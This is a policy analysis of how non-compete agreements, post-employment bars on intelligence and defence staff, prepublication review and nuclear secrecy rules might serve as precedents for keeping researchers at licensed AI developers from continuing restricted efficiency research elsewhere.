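Inventors in Michigan changed jobs more often than before, but their rate of moves rose more slowly than the rate elsewhere, so the fall was only relative. Patent records also don't show what happens to people who stop patenting, so an inventor who quit and never worked again would look the same as one who never left.

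Specialists had fewer job options under a non-compete. A general programmer can find work outside the employer's market, while a speech-recognition scientist may find suitable jobs only at competitors. Frontier AI researchers are more like the scientist, so a fall of about 16% is a better starting estimate for them than 8%.

### Inventors who left the state

A Michigan inventor could also take a job in a state whose courts would not enforce the non-compete. In *Regional disadvantage?*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) used the same change in the law to measure how many did. They built career histories for 540,780 inventors, matched Michigan inventors with similar ones in the ten comparison states, and counted the patents that showed a move to a new employer in another state that did not enforce non-competes.

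| Share of patents that showed such a move | Before the change | After the change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.24% | 0.32% | 1.35 |
| Comparison states | 0.20% | 0.13% | 0.68 |

The risk of leaving Michigan roughly doubled relative to the comparison states, but the absolute effect was small. If Michigan had followed the other states' trend, about 0.16% of its patents would have shown a move, so the change in the law added about 1.6 moves per 1,000 patents.

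Slightly more than half of the doubling comes from the fall in the comparison states, which is a weakness. The researchers traced that fall mainly to California and Connecticut, and the result held when they left both out. Their other checks are reassuring. Michigan inventors became less likely to move to states that enforced non-competes. There was no similar outflow from Ohio, whose economy was also struggling, and companies did not transfer more of their own Michigan inventors to other states. The effect also remained when all moves to California were excluded, so the pull of Silicon Valley does not explain it.

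The inventors who left were disproportionately the most valuable. The relative risk of leaving was 187% higher in Michigan than in the comparison states for inventors whose patents had drawn more citations than the median, and 46% higher for the rest. It was 236% higher for inventors with many past collaborators and 37% higher for those with few. Well-known inventors hear about more jobs and receive more offers.

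This is the literature's most worrying result for displacement. A non-compete that can be enforced in one place but not another discourages local job moves and encourages people to leave the area, especially those who could contribute most elsewhere. If Britain made DeepMind enforce long non-competes as part of a research limit, some of its best researchers would have a stronger reason to leave for California, where a British regulator could not supervise them. Moving to another country is harder than moving from Michigan to Minnesota, but AI companies can pay for visas and lawyers.

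An employer with several offices can make the move easy. Marx and colleagues met an engineer in New York whose former employer had threatened to sue him for joining a rival internet-search company. The rival changed its offer from its New York office to its California one. The engineer said the non-compete was the only reason he worked in California.

### Hawaii frees its technology workers

Hawaii changed its law in the opposite direction, banning non-competes at technology businesses from 1 July 2015. The law defined these businesses mainly as software companies. Legislators argued that non-competes drove skilled workers away and forced new spinouts to set up elsewhere.

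*Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) used payroll data from spring 2013 to early 2017 to compare Hawaii's software sector with other industries in Hawaii and with the software sector in other states. Before Hawaii's non-compete ban, about 9.1% of the sector's workers left their employer in an average quarter. The paper's preferred estimate is that the ban raised this rate by one percentage point, or about 11%. The ban also raised new hires' pay by 4.2%, though average pay across the sector rose by only 0.7%.

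These data count every departure, including dismissals, and don't show where people went. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Effects of Noncompete Agreement Reforms* (2023) points out that the law also banned clauses against recruiting former colleagues. Teams leaving together may therefore account for some of the increase.

The effect was also strongest in the first year, which is odd because the ban covered only new contracts, so its effect should have grown as more people signed them. Perhaps some employers stopped enforcing old contracts as well. The data cover only one small state and less than two years, which is too little to settle the question.

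Balasubramanian and colleagues also followed workers in 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Over eight years, technology workers who started a job in a state with average enforcement of non-competes held about 8% fewer jobs than similar workers in a state with no enforcement, and they earned 4.6% less in total. Those who started in stricter states were also more likely to move to another state while staying in the same industry. Comparing states gives weaker evidence than studying a sudden change in the law, but the results support the Michigan finding without relying on patents.

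### Fewer spinouts, but stronger ones

New companies matter more to a research limit than moves between large rivals, because those rivals would probably all hold licences. *Screening Spinouts?* (Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara, 2018) uses data on 5.5 million new firms. According to Maryland Smith Research (2017), these firms were founded in 30 states between 1990 and 2008.

The researchers used law firms as a baseline to separate the effect of non-competes from each state's general business climate. *Enforcing Covenants Not To Compete*, an earlier version of the work, explains that they chose law firms because no state's courts enforce non-competes between law firms and departing lawyers. If a state that strictly enforces non-competes has few software spinouts but as many new law firms as other states, its non-compete rules are a plausible reason.

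One study found fewer spinouts in the founder's own industry where non-competes were enforced more strictly. But those spinouts started larger, survived their early years more often and grew faster if they survived. The researchers think non-competes mostly discourage weaker founders, while the strongest go ahead anyway.

This pattern would make non-competes less useful in supporting a research limit. Preventing ten small startups achieves little if one group of famous researchers still raises a billion dollars, so the fall in the number of spinouts would overstate the reduction in restricted research. On the other hand, licensed developers would all be large, and Evan Starr notes in the university's summary that large companies pursue departing staff more routinely because they can afford the litigation.

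*The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers 2024) found a similar result using employment histories from LinkedIn. The legal changes it studied came mostly from state supreme court rulings (Jeffers 2018, an earlier draft). Stricter enforcement reduced departures in knowledge-intensive occupations and the number of new firms in the same sectors. It also led established firms to invest more in physical capital. An AI developer that felt surer of keeping its staff might likewise buy more chips, which would work against a government's efforts to slow the field.

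Two studies of startup funding suggest that AI spinouts are unusually hard to discourage in California. Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson found that extra venture capital produced more new firms in regions that did not enforce non-competes than in regions that did. An earlier study by Sorenson and Toby Stuart found that new biotech companies tended to form after existing ones listed on the stock market, especially where enforcement was weak. If a licensed developer in California listed its shares, hundreds of researchers could have both the money and the freedom to leave.

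Gerald Carlino of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia reached a different conclusion about Michigan, finding "little support" for the view that enforcement lowers the rate at which new firms appear, according to Today's General Counsel's *Enforcing Noncompetes Creates Startup Jobs, Study Concludes* (2023). The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Starr and his co-authors found an effect only on startups whose founders stayed in their own industry, and a fall in that group could easily be missed in a count of all new firms. Spinouts that continued restricted research would belong to that group.

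### The Silicon Valley thesis

The best-known argument about non-competes concerns Silicon Valley and Route 128, the cluster of technology companies along the highway around Boston. In the 1970s the two were rival centres of the American computer industry, but by the 1990s Silicon Valley was far ahead. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, attributed much of this lead to a culture in which engineers changed jobs often and shared what they knew.

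Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in 1999 that non-compete law explained the difference in culture between California and Massachusetts. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not, so Californian engineers could take their knowledge to another firm or start their own. Gilson called California's ban "the causal antecedent" of its fast-moving job market. He also thought the ban was a historical accident from the state's early years, which would mean legislators had not chosen it because the state already had a mobile technical workforce.

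Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested this idea in 2006 with monthly survey data from the 20 largest metropolitan areas. Computer workers changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in clusters outside California. The rate was similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law mattered, not just Silicon Valley's culture. But Californians in other industries changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, although California's ban on non-competes covers them too. The researchers cautioned that they had no direct evidence that the ban caused the difference and could not rule out local culture as the cause.

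There are other reasons to doubt that the ban on non-competes was the main reason California's technology industry outgrew Boston's. Many Californian employers used non-competes despite the ban. The economist Mark Garmaise found them at 58% of the large public companies he studied in the state. Even a void non-compete can deter staff from leaving. Boston's computer makers had also concentrated on minicomputers, which lost their market to cheaper machines.

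A ban on non-competes may help a cluster of startups form, but Michigan's history shows that it doesn't keep one going by itself. Some 500 firms entered the car industry before 1915, and Detroit then resembled Silicon Valley in many ways. The state's ban lasted until 1985, but by then a few giant companies had dominated the industry for decades.

The Michigan experiment supports Gilson's claim that enforcement reduces job moves, but a difference of 8%, or even 20%, seems too small to explain most of Silicon Valley's lead. Overriding California's ban on non-competes for AI researchers would leave the region's investors, experienced founders and professional networks in place, and they would still help people who wanted to leave their employers.

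### Fewer moves or less research

Non-competes can reduce job moves without reducing research, since a Michigan inventor who stayed could continue the same work for the same employer. Under a licence, an efficiency researcher who stayed would have to do something else, so preventing a departure would stop more of the targeted research than it did in Michigan.

Non-competes also seem to reduce innovation overall. In *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023, revised January 2026), Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei found that stricter enforcement led firms to spend more on research but produce fewer patents. They attribute the drop in patents to a real loss of innovation, partly because knowledge spreads less when inventors stay where they are. An earlier version, *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, covers every change in state law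 between 1991 and 2014. It found that an average increase in enforceability cut patents by 16–19%, weighted by how often later patents cited them.

A government that wanted to slow AI as a whole might welcome a loss of that size. If it wanted to stop only efficiency research, it would also slow work it had no reason to restrict.

The effect on ambitious research is less certain. Raffaele Conti found more highly cited patents in Florida after the state began enforcing non-competes more strictly, and fewer in Texas after enforcement loosened. Conti suggests that firms take bigger risks when their inventors are less likely to leave with the results. Marx objects that Conti did not show the trends before the legal changes, so the shifts in patenting may already have been under way.

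*Born Different* (Baslandze and Vardishvili, 2025) linked American patents from 1976 to 2006 to individual inventors. It counted a firm as a spinout if the firm's first patent application named someone who had previously invented at another firm. By this definition, 28% of patenting firms were spinouts. Spinouts filed more and better patents than other new firms, and the best innovations came from spinouts whose founders had left technologically leading firms.

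In a model that Baslandze and Vardishvili fitted to these data, a parent firm's innovation falls by about 13 percentage points when an inventor leaves to found a spinout, and takes about five years to recover. Even so, they estimate that abolishing non-competes would raise American economic growth by 0.10 percentage points.

In the ordinary economy, the parent company's loss offsets part of the spinout's gain. But under an actor-based rule, the parent would already have stopped its restricted research, so a departure could not reduce that research further. The departure could still slow the parent's permitted work, including work on safety.

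### Applying the results to frontier AI staff

Most of these studies concern ordinary inventors or technology workers, and they measure the average effect of a law on everyone, including people who never signed a non-compete. In a survey by Marx, 43% of engineers had signed one within the previous ten years. If the same was true of Michigan's inventors, and the change in the law affected only those who had signed, an average fall of 8% implies a fall of about 19% among them. A licence that required every researcher to sign could therefore have a larger effect than the Michigan average.

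Researchers at licensed developers also have more money and better offers. Marx reports that employers file only about a thousand non-compete lawsuits a year in a workforce of nearly 150 million, so the clauses must work mainly through fear and uncertainty. In his survey, only 12.6% of the engineers who had signed a non-compete took legal advice first. A researcher with a multimillion-dollar offer can hire a good lawyer, and the new employer can cover the cost of a lawsuit or a year without work. But the old employer also has more reason to sue.

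Executives are the closest group to AI researchers in pay. Garmaise studied the five best-paid executives at each of 2,610 public companies between 1992 and 2004, when Florida, Texas and Louisiana changed their non-compete rules. After a state tightened its rules, moves within an industry became 47% less likely, while moves to other industries did not change. High pay evidently did not free these executives from their contracts. Garmaise could track moves only to other public companies, so the study would have missed executives who left to run startups.

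In the earlier high case, non-competes that cut departures by 16%, as for Michigan's specialists, would lower the share of research that continues outside from about 30% to 25%, and the five-year efficiency gain from 5.2-fold to 4-fold. A 47% cut, as for Garmaise's executives, would lower the gain to about 2.4-fold. Both calculations assume that non-competes bind researchers wherever they go and deter founders as much as people who join existing companies. The studies of migration and spinouts suggest that neither assumption holds for the best researchers.

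### The cost of keeping researchers idle

Some people respond to a non-compete by leaving their field. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition, now a branch of AI. Those who changed jobs while under a non-compete were almost three times as likely to leave the industry as those without one. A third of the people who left the industry gave the non-compete as their reason, although no employer had sued any of them. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical professionals in Michigan switched industries more often after 1985, and that those who switched earned less. Their skills were probably worth less in their new jobs.

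A research limit works as intended when an efficiency researcher switches to drug discovery. But under an ordinary non-compete, someone who studies how to detect deception in AI models would face the same wait before joining a rival's safety team. A startup that tests models for dangerous behaviour might also count as a competitor, depending on the contract's wording.

In the earlier low case, only 20% of the people who leave continue restricted research at an unbound organisation. If everyone who leaves must sit out a year, four of every five idle years fall on people who would have done something else. In the high case, one in ten idle years do. Blanket non-competes are therefore most wasteful when displacement is a small problem.

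Developers could exempt safety work, but someone would have to decide what counts. A cheaper way to train models also lets a safety team run more experiments, so a researcher who wanted to avoid the wait could describe that project as safety work.

Non-competes may also discourage people who stay. Guido Buenstorf and colleagues found no loss of effort in a laboratory experiment, but On Amir and Orly Lobel found in a similar unpublished experiment that people under a non-compete spent less time on a task and gave up more often. Neither experiment is much like years of work on a hard research problem.

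Non-competes also make it harder for employers to recruit. The Michigan lawyer Louis Rabaut told Marx and colleagues that companies in the state had liked the "hiring shield" against rivals, then realised that they had lost a "hiring sword". If a licence required strict non-competes, a talented graduate might avoid licensed developers and go straight to a startup or a university. That graduate would not be counted as a departure, but could still do restricted research there.

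## Cooling-off periods and lifelong duties after defence and intelligence work

Statutes already restrict what some people do after leaving a job, mostly those who held public office or worked in the armed forces or intelligence agencies. These laws impose three kinds of duty. A timed bar rules out certain jobs or contacts for months or years. A permission duty requires a person to get official approval before taking a job. A lifelong secrecy duty allows the new job but forbids the person to disclose what they learned in the old one. Each duty would affect a researcher leaving a licensed developer differently, and legislators designed hardly any of them to stop people from doing similar work for another company in the same country.

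### Bars on contacts and bars on jobs

The main American law on former federal officials is section 207 of the federal criminal code. It mostly restricts contacts with the government, though it is known as a cooling-off law. *18 U.S.C. § 207*, a summary from the Office of Government Ethics, explains that the law's seven restrictions limit what a former official may do on a new employer's behalf, but none stops anyone from accepting a job with any employer, public or private. In the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, as it stood in November 2026, the central offence is knowingly contacting a government official with the intent to influence them.

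How long the bar lasts depends on the subject and the person's rank. An official who personally worked on a contract or a lawsuit may never represent anyone else in it before the government. If the matter only fell within the official's responsibility during their last year, the bar lasts two years. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency on any subject for one year, or two years for the most senior. A wilful breach can bring five years in prison. The law exempts contacts that only provide scientific or technological information, if the agency's procedures allow them. A government scientist could start building models at a company within days of leaving and later explain the results to former colleagues.

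Even limits on contacts are hard to enforce. In 1988 a jury convicted Lyn Nofziger, a former aide to President Reagan, of lobbying the White House for private clients within a year of leaving it. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1989 because the trial court had not required prosecutors to prove that he knew all the facts that made the contacts illegal.

The American Procurement Integrity Act does restrict pay from domestic companies. An official who played a key part in a contract worth more than $10 million may not accept pay from that contractor for a year. The official can still immediately join a competitor, or a division of the same contractor that makes different products. Congress was worried about officials doing favours for a future employer, so it had no reason to bar them from working elsewhere in the industry.

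A newer law for intelligence staff comes closer to restricting know-how. Section 3073a of Title 50 of the U.S. Code covers posts that an agency head has designated because they give access to exceptionally sensitive matters, including posts held by contractors and by members of the armed forces assigned to an agency. For 30 months after leaving such a post, a person may not work for or advise a foreign government on national security, intelligence, military matters or internal security. The ban is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria.

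The law also covers companies that a foreign government directs, or finances wholly or in major part, so a former officer cannot avoid it by joining a private contractor that a foreign ministry pays. A small state investment alone would not bring a company under the law. If a law on AI spinouts used the same test, the British government's stake in Ineffable Intelligence would probably not count unless it made up most of the company's funding.

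Agency heads can waive the bar for up to five years at a time if they find that the job will not harm national security. Time under a waiver does not count toward the 30 months. Former staff must also report covered foreign jobs when they accept them and every year afterwards, and Congress set no end date for this duty. Knowingly breaking the bar or failing to report is punishable by up to five years in prison.

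Congress built up these rules gradually, starting with a 2014 law that required only reports. It added the 30-month bar in March 2022 and the permanent one that December. Amendments in December 2024 moved the power to grant waivers from the Director of National Intelligence to the heads of individual agencies. In April 2026, the temporary bar was still 30 months and the permanent list still had the same six countries, according to PolicyRisk's *Requirements for certain employment activities by former intelligence officers and employees*.

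The House intelligence committee has since backed a further restriction in its bill for fiscal year 2027. The Office of Rep. Ronny Jackson's *Rep. Ronny Jackson Advances Key National Security Provisions* describes a ten-year ban on Senate-confirmed intelligence officials representing entities controlled by foreign adversaries before the US government. The ban would lengthen a restriction on contacts but would not add any limits on technical work.

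The law on intelligence staff is too recent to have much of an enforcement record. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to send Congress a yearly count of former staff in covered foreign jobs, broken down by employer and government. With a similar count for AI, a regulator could at least see how much displacement was happening, which nobody can currently measure well.

### Project Raven

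The case that did most to prompt the 2022 law involved a team that moved from a licensed employer to an unlicensed one. After serving in American intelligence or the military, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke worked for an American contractor that helped the United Arab Emirates with cyber operations under a State Department licence. In 2016 they moved to DarkMatter, an Emirati company that took over the work. Their teams there built tools that could break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything. Reuters revealed the operation, known as Project Raven, in 2019.

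Prosecutors relied on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on military exports. Under ITAR, an American needs a licence to provide a "defence service", which means helping or training foreign persons to design, make, repair or use items on the US Munitions List. The duty has no end date. It applies wherever the American lives, even if nothing crosses a border or the person never held a clearance. A wilful breach can bring 20 years in prison.

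According to the Justice Department, the three men had been told several times that their work at DarkMatter was a defence service and needed a licence. In September 2021 they agreed with prosecutors to pay a total of $1,685,000 over three years, give up their security clearances for life and accept limits on future hacking work. Prosecutors would drop the charges if they complied. In 2022 the State Department also barred them from activities under ITAR for three years.

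The three still needed licences after changing employers because the duty to have one fell on each of them personally. An actor-based rule on AI research does not impose such a personal duty. The licensing penalties, however, came more than five years after the move and two years after journalists exposed the operation. By then their clients had used the tools against real targets. None of the three went to prison, and people with well-paid jobs abroad could well have found the payments tolerable. If punishing restricted AI research took five years, the results would probably be public by then.

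ITAR would also not cover most displacement of AI research. A cheaper way to train a language model is not normally on the Munitions List, and ITAR does not control information that is already public. Even for listed technology, the licence requirement applies to help given to foreign persons. A specialist who left one American defence company to do the same work for another, alongside American colleagues, would not be providing a defence service.

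### Australia's permission scheme

Australia's parliament passed a broader law, the *Defence Amendment (Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets) Act 2024*, after Western governments warned in 2022 that China was recruiting former military pilots to train its own. The Act generally prohibits former defence staff from doing any work for a foreign military or government body without authorisation. Defence staff include permanent members of the forces, reservists on continuous full-time service, and civil servants at the Defence Department and the Australian Submarine Agency. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison.

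A separate offence covers every other Australian citizen or permanent resident, including people who have never worked in defence. They need permission to train a foreign military or government body in military tactics or in technology on the first part of Australia's list of controlled defence goods, even if the training is unpaid or informal. This restriction depends on the content of the training, whereas former defence staff need permission for any kind of work for these bodies.

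The defence minister must refuse to authorise work that he or she reasonably believes would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations. For former staff, the minister considers their old role, how long they served, what information they saw and what they would do in the new job. An authorisation lasts at most three years. Applicants must wait 12 months before repeating a request, though they can appeal against a refusal. Humanitarian work and official duties for the United Nations or the Red Cross are exempt.

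The minister can exempt groups of people by role and by time since leaving, so some former staff do not need permission for life. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets* (2024), the restriction lapses after one, five or ten years, depending on the former job. An explanatory statement on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024) records that in August 2024 officials gave former air force air traffic controllers a separate, less burdensome limit of one year, after the part of Defence responsible for those jobs asked for it. The Australian Department of Defence has also consulted on further changes to the exemptions. A regulator of AI research could likewise set a long period for people who designed training methods and a short one, or none, for people who worked on products.

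The Australian Industry Group, an employers' association, lists the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and New Zealand as exempt countries in its publication *Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets (SAMS) Act 2024*. For other countries, the need for permission depends largely on who benefits from the work. Peter West, the department's chief security officer, told Naval Technology that a Boeing employee would need permission if India had hired the company for flight training, because India would be the final beneficiary. West also said the scheme was not an outright ban and harmless jobs would probably get quick approval.

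Quick approval may be harder to provide than West suggested. The offences took effect in August 2024, and the Australian Department of Defence reports receiving many applications. The Industry Group advises applicants to expect a wait of at least 60 business days, about 12 weeks, and they cannot start the job in the meantime. A permission scheme can therefore impose a short cooling-off period even on people who are eventually approved.

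The first criminal charge came in April 2026, against a 25-year-old army reservist from South Australia. Police allege in *SA Army reservist charged with breaching Defence legislation* (AFP, 2026) that he went to Ukraine in May 2025 and served as a drone operator in its armed forces without authorisation. They charged him after he came home, following a referral from the Defence Department.

One charge in nearly two years is weak evidence of how many people the law has deterred. The case is also quite different from the one that worried legislators, because Australia supports Ukraine and the alleged offender returned to a place where police could arrest him. A former pilot who moves to China and stays there is much harder to arrest. As the case illustrates, the people who are easiest to prosecute under a broad prohibition may not be those with the most dangerous knowledge.

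### Secrecy for life

Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and signed an agreement not to publish anything about the agency during or after his employment without its approval. He later published *Decent Interval*, a book about the CIA's activities in South Vietnam, without submitting the manuscript. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless ordered him to give the government all his profits from the book, including about $60,000 in advances.

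The majority reasoned that Snepp had held a position of trust and had broken that trust by skipping the review, whatever the book contained. A former officer who relies only on personal judgement may reveal something whose importance only the agency could recognise. The court made him forfeit his profits because a trial over damages might have forced the CIA to disclose more secrets. Three justices dissented.

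John Paul Stevens, writing for the dissenters, compared Snepp's promise to a non-compete. He argued that courts enforce a non-compete only if it is reasonable, and that most would reject one with no limit in time or place. He also quoted a 1916 British judgment that an employer may protect its secrets but not stop former staff from using the skill they gained at work. The majority answered that the law meant to preserve competition "has no bearing" on a contract that the CIA's director had made under a statutory duty to protect intelligence sources.

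Courts might not apply the ordinary rules on non-competes if Congress gave an agency an express duty to protect certain AI research and the agency had researchers sign secrecy agreements. But Snepp had made his promise to the government that employed him, about secrets that the government owned, whereas an AI researcher works for a private company, and the government may never have seen the research.

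Prepublication review has grown since 1980. Every American intelligence agency now imposes it for life on at least some of its former staff, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review*. Millions of former government employees are subject to it, according to Just Security's *A Step in the Right Direction for Prepublication Review* (2025). In a 2019 article about a lawsuit by five former officials, The Intercept reported, from a draft inspector general's report, that the CIA took about a year to review an average book. A delay that long could make a machine-learning paper obsolete, though it matters little for a memoir about the Vietnam War.

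The five officials argued that prepublication review violated their freedom of speech. On its page *Edgar v. Haines*, the ACLU, which represented them, objects to vague standards and to rules that cover people who never had access to sensitive information. A federal appeals court ruled against the officials in June 2021. According to Federal News Network, it called the review a reasonable way to serve the government's compelling interest in secrecy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

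In July 2024 the intelligence agencies received their first common rules on prepublication review, Directive 711. It required former staff to submit anything that a "fully-informed person" might reasonably think contained or derived from classified intelligence. Nobody outside the government can know what such a person would think, so a cautious author would have had to submit almost everything. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, clarified that authors need to submit material only if they think an informed intelligence professional might reasonably consider it classified. Just Security's contributors, who have criticised the system for years, called this a major improvement but still thought the standard vague.

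A similar problem would arise in AI. A former researcher who wants to publish a paper on data selection may not know that their old employer had found a closely related way to save compute. The regulator might know, but it could not explain its objection without revealing the method.

The government has been most effective when it has pursued authors' earnings. Matt Bissonnette, a former Navy SEAL who took part in the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, agreed in 2016 to give up more than $6 million from a book he had published without review. In 2020 a court awarded the government more than $5 million in earnings from Edward Snowden's memoir and speeches, even though he was in Russia. Stopping publication is harder. The same year, a judge declined to block a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser, because hundreds of thousands of copies had already been distributed.

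Forfeiture would do little to stop an academic from publishing, because academics earn no royalties from a paper and can post it for free within minutes. It might work better against a startup founder, who has valuable shares to lose, but a startup does not need to publish. Prepublication review would therefore interfere most with university research, which ordinary non-competes usually don't cover, and would hardly affect a spinout that kept its methods secret.

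### How far the analogy carries

The table compares the main rules and whether each would stop the move that matters most here, from one domestic employer to another.

| Rule | People covered | Length | Maximum prison term | Bars similar work at another domestic company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 207 | Former federal officials | One or two years, or for life on matters they handled | 5 years | No |
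| Section 3073a | People who held designated intelligence posts | 30 months, or for life for six countries | 5 years | Only if a foreign government directs or largely funds the work |
| ITAR licences | All US persons | No end date | 20 years | Only if the work helps foreign persons |
| Australia's 2024 law | Former defence staff, and citizens or residents who give certain training | One, five or ten years for many former staff, depending on role | 20 years | Only if a foreign government benefits |
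| Prepublication review | Former staff with access to secrets, and some without | Life | None for skipping review alone | No, but it restricts what they publish |

A former American cyber-intelligence officer can join a security company in Virginia the day after resigning and use nearly all the same skills. Legislators have accepted this because the new employer is usually on the government's side and often sells to it. Under an AI research limit, however, the government would be trying to keep a method from being developed anywhere, so a startup in San Francisco would be as much of a problem as one abroad. Section 3073a is a good model for stopping researchers from helping a rival state, but not a precedent for keeping them from joining other American companies.

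Consent is another weak point. Snepp signed his secrecy agreement when he joined the CIA. Intelligence staff receive written notice when they take a designated post, and Congress told the agencies to explain how people could opt out of such posts. Many AI researchers joined their employers before anyone had proposed a licence. A government could ask them to sign a new agreement, but those who most wanted to continue restricted research would have the most reason to refuse and leave.

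Giving people fair notice would make this problem worse. The permanent bar in section 3073a applies only to people who still held a designated post 45 days after their agency issued new regulations, so anyone who objected had time to leave. If an AI law gave similar notice, founders could resign during the notice period and take their teams with them. A law that also covered people who had already left would close this gap, but it would burden them in a way they had no chance to avoid. Courts might accept that more readily for a restriction on future work than for a criminal penalty on past conduct. Lawmakers could also keep the notice period very short.

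The restriction on speech would be harder to defend in court. In *Snepp* the justices relied on the government's power to restrict its own employees, even in activities the First Amendment would protect for others, but a licensed developer's staff are private citizens. A judge might accept a two-year ban on their running certain large experiments, since that mainly limits conduct, but a lifelong duty to submit every paper to an official would look much more like censorship.

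Enforcement would be easier than in intelligence in one respect, because fewer people would be involved. More than five million Americans held security clearances in 2014, whereas Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI. An agency could plausibly process a job report from each of them every year. But breaches would be harder to recognize. Officials can usually identify an intelligence officer's breach from the name of the new employer, and a lobbyist's from a meeting with an official. They could not tell from the job title "research scientist" at a startup whether someone is making models cheaper to train or easier to inspect. They would have to ask about the work itself, as Australian officials do, and then trust the answers or check them.

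A bar limited to restricted research would let people take other AI jobs immediately, so the government would not have to fund anything like garden leave.

### How long a bar would have to last

American law settled on 30 months for intelligence staff, and many lobbying bars last one or two years. To judge whether such periods would suit AI, suppose that a researcher's know-how loses half its value every *h* months. The share left after *T* months is then

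share left = 2^(−*T*/*h*)

Nobody has measured *h* for AI researchers, so any figure is an assumption. The pace of algorithmic progress offers a rough guide. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance level halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. If that pace holds, a team using eight-month-old methods needs twice as much compute as a rival with the latest ones, so the old methods are half as good by this measure. The threefold yearly gain that Barnett cites implies a similar halving time of 7.6 months.

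| Time away from restricted research | *h* = 5 | *h* = 8 | *h* = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 44% | 59% | 74% |
| 12 months | 19% | 35% | 55% |
| 30 months | 2% | 7% | 23% |

If the half-life *h* is 8 months, a six-month bar leaves most of the know-how intact, and a year leaves about a third. Australia's processing time of 12 weeks would leave about 79%. The 30 months that Congress chose for intelligence staff would leave almost none, though almost a quarter might remain at the high end of the range for *h*.

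These figures are based on a single rate of ageing for all know-how. A short secret can lose all its value in a day if somebody else publishes it. The ability to guess which ideas will still work at full scale probably stays useful longer than any particular method. The estimate also covers only pre-training, and newer areas such as training models to reason may change faster.

How quickly a researcher's knowledge goes stale also depends on the scale of the training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 20-fold gain over a decade for very small runs, which equals a halving every 28 months. At that rate 48% would be left after 30 months, so a bar that made a researcher's knowledge stale at a frontier developer might leave it quite useful to a group that trains tiny models. Most spinouts would fall between the two.

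The larger difficulty is that *h* depends on the research the government is trying to stop, because methods go out of date more slowly when fewer people are improving on them. In the earlier high case, outside research continues at 30% of its original level. If progress slows in proportion, the halving time rises from 8 months to about 27. A departing researcher's knowledge would then keep 73% of its value after a year and 46% after 30 months. It would take 100 months, more than eight years, to fall to 7%.

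In the low case, where only 1% of the research continues, 97% of the knowledge would still be current after 30 months, so little of it would become outdated during a cooling-off period of ordinary length. The period would still delay the researcher's own contribution, which might be useful, but afterwards they could resume almost where they had left off.

A research limit might therefore need a bar that lasts as long as the limit, which is closer to ITAR's open-ended licence than to a cooling-off period. Officials could instead lift the bar on a particular method once it became public, so that former staff were not the only people forbidden to use it. The regulator would then not have to guess *h*, but researchers who wanted to be free of the bar would have a reason to hope that someone outside the scheme published the method, or to arrange for it.

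## Nuclear secrecy, assistance licences and paid work for weapons scientists

American nuclear law imposes duties that never expire and that apply regardless of a person's employer. One set of rules makes certain information secret no matter who creates it. Another requires people to get permission before helping a foreign nuclear programme. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments also paid weapons scientists to work on something else.

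### Information that is secret from the start

Physicists in the United States began keeping nuclear secrets before their government asked them to. Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information* how Leo Szilard and other scientists, many of them refugees from Europe, tried from 1939 to persuade colleagues to withhold papers on nuclear fission. By June 1940 a committee of scientists was reviewing such papers before publication. Withheld papers would eventually appear under their original dates, so their authors did not lose credit.

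One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Secrecy kept them from seeing the American result, which might have corrected their mistake.

Congress made secrecy compulsory after the war. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found the two too hard to separate, and the final Act restricted nearly everything. A law on efficiency research would face the same problem, because a mathematical result about how models learn can also be a method for training them with less compute.

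The Act called the protected information Restricted Data. Under the 1954 Act that replaced it, the term covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Officials can remove information from the category by declassifying it.

Restricted Data is what specialists call "born classified". It is classified automatically, whereas most government secrets are classified only when an official decides they should be. This applies even if a private citizen works the information out at home with no government money. Quist points out that someone could create Restricted Data and then be forbidden to possess it for lack of a security clearance.

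The government has seldom used this power against private parties. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 printed copies. Since 1998, the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary has had to decide personally and in writing before privately created information counts as Restricted Data. The first such decision, in 2001, concerned a way of separating isotopes with lasers.

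The closest precedent for a limit on AI research dates from the 1960s, when the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies with permits for private research on uranium centrifuges to stop, and they did. Although this was only a request, the companies presumably had good reason to stay on friendly terms with an agency that controlled their access to secret information. A licensed AI developer would be in a similar position, but a spinout with no licence to lose would have less reason to comply.

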